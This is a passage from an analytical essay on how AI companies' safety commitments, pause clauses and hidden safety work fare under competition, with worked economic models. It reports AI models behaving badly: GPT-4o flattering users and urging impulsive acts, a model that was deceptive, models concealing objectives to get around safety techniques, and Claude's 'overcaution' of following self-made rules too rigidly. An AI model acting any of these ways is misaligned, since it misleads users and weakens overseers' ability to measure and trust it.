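Kaplan's reason explains why a company would want an exception for careless rivals, but the 2024 footnote already provided one. Version 2.2 would have let Anthropic lower its requirements if competitors had been moving ahead without safeguards. His reason doesn't explain why Anthropic also gave up the duty to pause in cases where nobody has shown that rivals are careless.

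A better defense is that Anthropic might have been unable to keep the old promise. Stopping a determined government from stealing a model's weights is very hard, and a company that could never manage it would have to stop building stronger models indefinitely or break its word. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues that honesty is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

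That worry is reasonable because the companies read one another's policies. OpenAI noted in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew on Meta's framework for some of its criteria.

Versions 1.0 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required particular safeguards or evidence that risks were acceptably low, and from 2024 the company could loosen these requirements if a rival was careless. Critics have sometimes overstated this promise. Semafor, for example, reported that Anthropic would have stopped training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. But Futurism's description of the change as dropping the company's core safety commitment is fair, because the general duty to pause is gone.

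Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's clause as allowing the release of a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This description omits the clause's four conditions, though none of them limits the clause to models below the Critical threshold. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) made a broader claim in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The claim is literally true, because the framework is voluntary and OpenAI decides when safeguards are sufficient. But a rule that a company can waive may still affect what it does if waiving it would embarrass the company or anger its staff.

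### How the least careful rival sets the standard

A company that promises to pause only if its rivals do loses little by keeping the promise. If two companies both delay a model for six weeks, neither loses ground to the other, and customers have no better model to switch to. The condition also gives each company a reason to be careful, because its care obliges the other to match it. An unconditional promise gives a rival no such reason, and the rival can use the six weeks to catch up.

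The condition fails when one company with a competitive model doesn't take part. Suppose four developers would each choose safeguards of strength 8 on a ten-point scale, and a fifth releases an equally capable model with safeguards of strength 2. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other four could all drop to 3 without breaking a promise, because they would still be more protective than the fifth. Customers would then find little difference in strictness among the five.

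The careless developer has to be a credible competitor, since a company with a much weaker model doesn't create the danger the clause addresses. As more developers reach the frontier, the chance that at least one of them is careless increases.

Anthropic's worry about a unilateral pause and the critics' worry about a conditional one both involve the same careless developer. A firm promise to pause may let that developer take the lead, while a conditional promise may prevent this but gives the other companies less reason to keep their safeguards strong. Which is worse depends on how much of the danger comes from the careless company's own models, and on whether the others' restraint could help bring about regulation.

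### Delays that no promise required

Both companies delayed models in 2026 after qualifying their promises. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market for months, although version 3.0 of its policy took effect on the day its staff began using an early version of the model, which might look like clearing the way for a launch. In November it also postponed a training run, partly to protect model weights. The new policy required neither delay on safety grounds unless one of the two situations in its appendix applied, which seems unlikely.

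So a company can slow down without a written duty. But Anthropic had the strongest model in the spring, and by the fall both companies were under pressure from outside the market. A company that had fallen behind and faced less outside pressure might decide differently. A firm promise is most useful in that situation, which neither company has faced since changing its rules.

OpenAI's rule about Critical models was tested in August 2026, when the company thought Astra might have reached that threshold for hacking. Besides its two-week training pause, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many research projects that used the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for it. The company released GPT-6 Astra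 two days later.

That was less than a complete halt, but OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed the rating when it paused the work, and the rule applied only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The episode suggests that the rule constrained OpenAI somewhat, although OpenAI wrote the standard that allowed it to continue. Neither company appears to have used its exception for careless rivals. OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it was using its exception, so the lack of an announcement is evidence that it hasn't.

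OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, but kept the framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's guidelines were early, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize them.

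OpenAI's proposal for common capability limits would make the condition mutual. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. Shared limits would also constrain a careless rival, but only if the rival signed up. OpenAI hasn't yet said where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

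## Which costs users, investors and rivals can see

A company that promises to pause only if its competitors do has to find out what they are doing. Customers and shareholders have a similar problem, since they can reward or punish an AI company only for what they know about. They may notice a safety measure's drawbacks for them or notice that the company has stopped taking the measure, and people often confuse these two observations.

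### Two predictions about what a company will cut

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that customers will switch to a less aligned model if it does their task better, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. This suggests that companies will first cut the alignment costs that users notice. Leike also wrote that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain a significant tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them.

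The other prediction is that work nobody sees is cut first, because cutting it brings no penalty. The basic idea comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can judge some qualities before they pay, such as price, and others by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Darby and Karni added "credence" qualities, which buyers struggle to judge even after using the product. For example, a patient can't tell from how they feel after surgery whether the appendix removed was healthy or diseased. The risk of losing repeat business limits this kind of cheating, but in their analysis competition doesn't eliminate it.

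Chatbot users can easily judge price and speed, and they notice refusals with use. How well the model resists helping someone else make a weapon is a credence quality, which users can't judge even after using the product, because their own conversations go the same way whether or not the safeguard works.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed how rewarding visible work can damage hidden work. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get less teaching of curiosity, which no test measures. If the employer can measure the visible work exactly, the best bonus for each unit of it is

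$$b = B_1 - k\,B_2$$

Here $B_1$ is the value of an extra unit of visible work, $B_2$ is the value of an extra unit of hidden work, and $k$ is how much hidden work each extra unit of visible work displaces. Suppose a lesson on test material is worth $1 to the school, a lesson that builds curiosity is worth $2, and each test lesson displaces half a curiosity lesson. The best bonus is $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$, so the school should pay a flat salary.

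A school can choose to reward visible results less, but an AI company's customers can't make that choice together, because each of them buys the faster or cheaper model for their own reasons. The market therefore keeps rewarding visible quality in full, however much hidden work that displaces.

A company that wants to profit from dropping a safety measure would have to consider both effects. Its gain is roughly

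$$G = s + v - dP$$

where $s$ is the spending it saves, $v$ is the revenue it gains because the product is better or arrives sooner, $d$ is the chance that outsiders find out, and $P$ is what it loses if they do. Suppose loosening a misuse classifier saves $1 million and wins back $20 million from annoyed customers. Everyone notices, and critics cost the company $5 million, so it gains $16 million. Shortening the tests on a new model saves $8 million and brings in $6 million of earlier sales. If outsiders would do $100 million of damage but have only a 5% chance of finding out, the company gains $9 million. An evaluator inside the company who raised that chance to 50% would turn the gain into a loss of $36 million.

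These numbers are invented, but they show why both predictions can be true of the same company. Leike was concerned with $v$, and the economists with $d$.

### What users respond to

Leike treated a 10% performance tax as a 10% increase in the product's price, which is right only if inference compute makes up the whole price. If it makes up half, using 10% more compute raises the price by 5%.

Customers may also care less about price than he feared. *An Empirical 100 Trillion Token Study with OpenRouter* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one API, which makes switching very easy. Models that were 10% cheaper were used only about 0.5–0.7% more. Expensive models are usually better, though, so the comparison probably understates how many customers would leave if a company raised a model's price. OpenAI and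 Anthropic clearly think price matters, since each cut the price of its best public model by 20% in 2026.

The best evidence on how delay affects usage is old and comes from web search. Jake Brutlag of Google reported in 2009 that slowing search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds reduced daily searches per person by 0.2% to 0.6%. Chatbot users will wait minutes for a reasoning model, so they presumably mind only delays that don't improve the answer, and delays from safety checks are usually of that kind.

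Refusals anger people, and so does the suspicion of a hidden refusal. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried in June to limit Fable 5's help with some AI research. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would quietly make its work less effective, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations.

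Users couldn't see this happening, but Anthropic had described it in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The day after launch, Ethan Caballero posted that he had never seen AI researchers so angry. Critics also called the measure monopolistic because it affected people building their own AI models. Anthropic apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

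Suspicion continued after the apology. In November Pietro Schirano, whose LinkedIn page lists contract work as an Anthropic engineer, complained that Claude tried to sabotage his machine-learning research "at every stage". He had built a tool that sent the work to rival models. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company didn't degrade answers about AI research while Claude was running, but had limited some research skills while training Fable 5.2. In those skills the model was about as capable as the weaker Opus 5.5. Arbus later attributed some other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude follows rules it makes for itself too rigidly during long tasks.

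To a user, a skill the developer removed, a rule the model made up and an ordinary mistake all look like bad work and are hard to tell apart. After June, customers had a reason to suspect that the developer had removed a skill. One engineer's tool and a Reddit thread show that hiding a restriction isn't enough to keep it from hurting the company, at least if the company also publishes honest system cards, though they don't show how many people left.

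Customers can dislike a model that ranks high on benchmarks. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by more than ten points on a programming test, but according to Mowshowitz it was one of the three Opus models that people disliked. Users seem to care more about how a model handles their own work than about its rank.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and had to decide whether to act on its users' ratings or its testers' doubts. It later described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

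The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful in testing. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's best guess was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts).

OpenAI's automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, so it had only this vague concern to weigh against the encouraging results, and it released the model.

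OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28. It said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over concerns about behavior even when A/B tests looked good.

A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer when reading it. A user praised for a bad business plan may gladly press the button and learn only a year later that the advice was bad. Honesty is partly a credence quality, meaning one that users can't easily judge even after using the product, and OpenAI had trained the model on ratings that couldn't measure it.

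Outsiders discovered ChatGPT's flattery within days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody notices when hidden quality falls. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and the worst examples were absurd enough to share. Flattery that might have pleased someone in their own conversation was recognizable as a pattern across twenty screenshots. Milder flattery might have lasted much longer.

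### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Ninety-four of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Safety appears in the document as a selling point, a cost and a political danger.

Anthropic uses the cover to promote its unusual legal structure, which it describes as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. A buyer learns before reading any numbers that the company may sometimes put other goals ahead of profit.

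The clearest cost comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contract protections.

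This is withheld capability, but most of the customers who might leave never wanted it. A hospital group has no use for autonomous weapons, but it might hesitate to depend on a supplier that the government calls a security risk. Leike's argument is about customers who leave because a product does a task worse, so it doesn't cover this kind of loss.

Anthropic also faces a broader political risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company expects criticism of its public positions to continue and thinks regulators might enforce rules against it but not against similar rivals. Anthropic doesn't promise investors that it will speak out less. Some of this cost may come from its manner, since Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as more openly confrontational than OpenAI even where the two companies differ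 little in substance.

Anthropic also admitted weaknesses that it would be unlikely to advertise. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company conceded its safeguards "are incomplete" and may fail. Nolan adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose such weaknesses, because investors can sue over what a prospectus leaves out. But a risk factor warns only of what might happen, so a company could halve its safety research without changing the warning.

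Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic postponed a training run on its own, which should have surprised anyone who agreed with him.

### Anthropic's shares and the postponed training run

In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Anthropic's delay of its next model on November 30 looked like a test of this. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

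This is weak evidence that investors like safety, because the shares had been moving by similar amounts for less obvious reasons. Anthropic sold them at $83 on November 19, in a record offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety). The next day they fell 8.5% in a broad retreat from AI stocks (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). On November 23 they fell again, even though the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, was up 5.8% that afternoon (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*). On November 24 they dropped roughly another 12%, to a low of $76, and Inquisitr found no clear cause (2026, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*). On December 4 they gained 11% and closed at $91.88, according to EconoTimes.

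Nolan also mentions that, over the weekend before the announcement, Anthropic was rumored to have made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought they were overblown. Investors who believed them might have bought the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote about training.

The size of the rise, $105 billion on a value of $1.5 trillion, is another reason for doubt. For Anthropic to be worth 7% more only because the delay made a ruinous disaster less likely, its chance of ruin would have to fall from, say, 20% to about 14%. Six weeks of security work probably can't reduce the risk that much.

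Investors can see that Anthropic has delayed a training run, but the delay's cost would also be hard to work out from the share price. With the assumptions used for the Mythos hold, six weeks without a model that adds 10% to third-quarter sales costs about $0.8 billion, or four cents on an $83 share. Under the harsher assumption that every future dollar of profit arrives six weeks late, the company's value falls by 1.1%, or about $16 billion, at a discount rate of 10% a year. Even that drop would be much smaller than the swings the shares were making in an ordinary week.

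### Why the third quarter was slower

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and safety is only one of several possible explanations. According to Mowshowitz, the company's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. He thought the drop was small because people already knew that Anthropic's models had gone through a difficult period.

Some of the explanations he lists fit the timing better than others. Slow summer business should have hurt OpenAI too, so it can't explain why Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. The government's shutdown of Fable 5 fell almost entirely in June, so if anything it lowered second-quarter revenue and made third-quarter growth look better.

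The 30-day retention rule applied for most of the quarter, so the timing fits, but it should have affected mainly regulated businesses and others that had paid for zero data retention. Disappointment with the Opus models would have affected all customers. Separate sales figures for banks and software companies would help distinguish the two causes. Without them, there is evidence that investors noticed slower growth, but not that they knew how much of it was due to safety.

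### What rivals can work out

Competitors know more than customers because they build the same kind of product and read what the others publish. They also have an incentive to find out what a rival's safety work costs it, because this helps them decide where to compete.

Users, investors and rivals can learn something from release dates, but usually not the reason for a delay. OpenAI sold version 6 of Astra and then version 6.2, so any rival could infer that something had gone wrong with 6.1. The gap in the version numbers would have looked the same if the model had been too weak or too expensive to run. Outsiders learned that it had been deceptive only through press reports and an OpenAI executive.

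Price lists are even less useful. A rival couldn't have worked out from the price of Claude that Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to its compute, because the rival didn't know Anthropic's profit margin. It learned the figure from a paper Anthropic published. A later paper on a design that used much less compute gave competitors the method as well as the figure, so Anthropic's work on its own operating cost may have reduced theirs.

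Outsiders can learn the most about withheld capability from system cards, which describe the subjects a safeguard covers. Rivals can use this information in sales, as Amodei says they do with Anthropic's biology limits. Rivals also hear complaints directly from customers thinking of switching.

Rivals can also learn about these costs from the people they hire. Leike ran the team that was supposed to get the 20% of compute OpenAI had promised, and then went to work for Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements limit what someone in his position can tell a new employer, but he would still have a good idea of which promises OpenAI's managers kept.

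Rivals still can't see how a company divides its compute, how many hours its testers spent on a model or where it set a classifier's threshold. Audited compute reports like those Larsen and Dean propose would reveal the compute split.

A company can measure fairly well how fast its rivals are moving but has to guess how careful they are. Managers who want to cut testing can assume that rivals have already cut theirs. Audited reports would make that excuse harder, though a company might also discover that its rivals really were spending less on testing.

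### Amodei, Calvin and the race to the top

Amodei believes that visible safety work can offset some of its own cost. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that when candidates accept a job because Anthropic does some responsible thing X, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Almost every time a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies have become much more interested in X. He says the same sometimes happens with customers and the media.

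The claim is plausible because leading AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. But it comes from the person doing the recruiting, and he doesn't name any X or any company that changed. OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators, made in the same month as Anthropic's, is probably the best public example, although the White House was also pressing in that direction.

Calvin had challenged Anthropic's record in October, after the leak of a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Calvin's nine complaints and Amodei's reply. The reply listed nine decisions from the previous year that Amodei called "very costly to us commercially". The table below lists all nine decisions. Its last two columns are inferences from the decisions themselves.

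| Amodei's example | Likely cost to Anthropic | Who would notice if Anthropic reversed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backing SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political hostility | Legislators and the press |
| Strict biology safeguards | Blocked scientists | Biologists, within a day |
| Holding back Mythos | Sales and part of its lead | Everyone |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political hostility | People who follow AI policy |
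| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Government contracts, nervous customers | The Pentagon, and perhaps nobody else for a while |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Political allies | Officials and chip companies |
| Not selling to companies based in China | Sales | Those companies and Anthropic's rivals |
| Detailed risk reports and system cards | Staff time, material for critics | Anyone who reads them |
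| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Shareholders' money | Shareholders |

Outsiders already knew about all of these. Amodei was arguing in public and could hardly have persuaded readers by asking them to trust that Anthropic tests its models longer than it has to. The race to the top has the same limitation. Recruits can praise only the practices they have heard of, so other companies are pressed to match those practices but not the hidden work.

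Some of Calvin's objections were about what happens inside Anthropic. He objected to the amount of compute the company uses to speed up its own AI research, to Claude "leading" 26% of its AI development tasks, to the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, and to a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models. His other complaints were about a team designing custom chips, $500 billion in compute deals, the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's hacking incidents on a misconfiguration.

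Amodei answered that the complaints about chips and compute deals, and the two about AI research, concerned ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions on Amodei's list had cost the company a lot, but thought other legitimate considerations had left it little choice in several cases. If so, a few of those decisions are weaker evidence than they appear that the company chose to accept losses for safety.

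Calvin could quote the 26% only because Anthropic had published it. The anger in June had also begun with Anthropic's own disclosure, when the company described its hidden safeguards in the system card. Companies that disclose more give critics more specific grounds for complaint, a disadvantage that rivals can avoid by saying less.

Amodei's two claims are also in some tension. Strict safeguards aren't a sacrifice if they bring in enough recruits and customers to cover their cost, but if they cost a great deal, a rival that cares only about money has no reason to copy them. Both claims can be true for a while if recruits value a practice most when few companies have it. Once competitors adopt it, Anthropic loses its hiring advantage but everyone's models are a little safer, which is what Amodei says he wants.

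Unlike customers, recruits eventually see the hidden work. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, a news site, and had resigned by the time it went public. He told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. On the day the shares began trading, he spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic in recent months. The company can therefore lose staff over work that outsiders can't check. But Amodei says it has recruited from thousands of candidates, so it can probably replace most of the people who leave.
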